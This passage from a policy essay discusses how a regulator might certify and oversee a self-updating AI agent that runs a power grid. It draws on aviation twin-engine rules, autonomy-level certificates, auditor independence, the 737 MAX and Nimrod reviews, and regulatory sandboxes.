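The rules for long flights by twin-engine airliners are a closer precedent. Until 1985, US rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport. The FAA then raised the limit to 120 minutes, and in 1988 to 180, for airlines and aircraft with good enough records. The target was no more than about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and 0.02 for the 180-minute limit. The scheme succeeded, and twin-engine aircraft now fly most long routes over oceans.

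It worked partly because single engine shutdowns are common enough to count and rarely kill anyone. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance of losing the remaining engine during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000 if the engines fail independently, though contaminated fuel could stop both. A grid regulator could similarly count blocked commands and power lines that come within 2% of their limits. If it counted only dangerous commands, it would need three years without one to be 95% confident that they occur less than once a year. An agent updated weekly would have changed 156 times by then.

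*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a certificate that limits how independently an agent may act. Its five levels describe the user's role, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who can only watch and use an emergency switch. The developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it acts at a given level and no higher. A government agency, non-profit or company then tests the agent and issues the certificate.

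The grid agent would be at the highest level, because dispatchers can switch it off but don't approve its commands. Feng and colleagues think the risks at that level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. To get a certificate for a lower level, the company would have to add approvals. These would give dispatchers a chance to stop a bad command but wouldn't show that they would recognise one. The certificate also applies to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and a change in any of them, including an update from learning, can invalidate it. Renewal may be quicker after a minor update, but somebody would have to decide every week whether the latest update was minor.

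### Who pays the certifier

A certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to approve their products. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories also cut their pollution. A grid regulator could adopt all three changes, though random assignment would be the hardest because there is a shortage of qualified firms.

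Letting a company certify its own work on the authority's behalf is risky. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the FAA. After two crashes killed 346 people, a US House committee reported in 2020 that some of these employees had failed to pass important information to the agency. Certifying the developer or its process would make the authority more dependent on company staff, who would supply most of the evidence. A boundary on an agent's commands is easier for an outsider to check, because they can send a forbidden command and see whether the boundary blocks it.

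### Paperwork, small utilities and rare disasters

Preparing a safety case can take the place of making a system safe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the dangers that caused the loss, and that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Cases* (2023) requires its teams to maintain a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument throughout a system's life. Live data would not have corrected the assumption that the Nimrod was safe, and a display of green status lights could encourage it. An inspector should be able to pick any claim in a safety case and ask what result would prove it wrong.

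The cost of certification falls most heavily on small companies. Rushby called even traditional certification "hugely expensive", and continuous monitoring adds to the cost. If an approval costs $500,000, that is 25 cents per customer for a utility with two million customers and $25 for one with 20,000. Small utilities could share the cost of examining the developer and its release process, since these are the same for every buyer. Each would still need its own limits, grid model and rehearsals. For some small utilities, a conventional controller will be cheaper and safer.

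Operating data also contain little information about disasters that happen once in a generation. If a certain kind of storm strikes a grid once in 30 years on average, there is a 72% chance that ten years of records contain none. A permission that widens with experience might therefore reach its maximum before the agent has faced such a storm. Near misses help only when the disaster develops through events that the company counts. For other disasters, the authority has to rely on simulated storms and on limits that apply however good the agent's record is.

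### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out a product under an authority's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Energy sandboxes have mostly been about markets. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, opened one in 2017 and used it for trials such as electricity trading between neighbours. Ofgem found that many applicants needed advice on the existing rules more than an exemption from them.

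Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency ran a sandbox on AI and published the results in November 2023. Specialists discussed how a company might justify proposed uses of AI at nuclear sites. The exercise gave regulators and companies practice in making and questioning such justifications, but it did not license a learning system.

The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes. A developer that takes part receives a report it can use in its conformity assessment. If the developer follows the agreed plan in good faith, the authorities won't fine it under the Act for breaches during the trial, although it remains liable for damage.

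A grid company could use such a sandbox to compare the five kinds of certificate without risking a blackout. The developer would retrain the agent every week for a year while it ran in shadow mode, and the authority would occasionally plant a faulty version or a false measurement. They could then count how many of these faults would have ended approval under each kind of certificate, and how long that would have taken.
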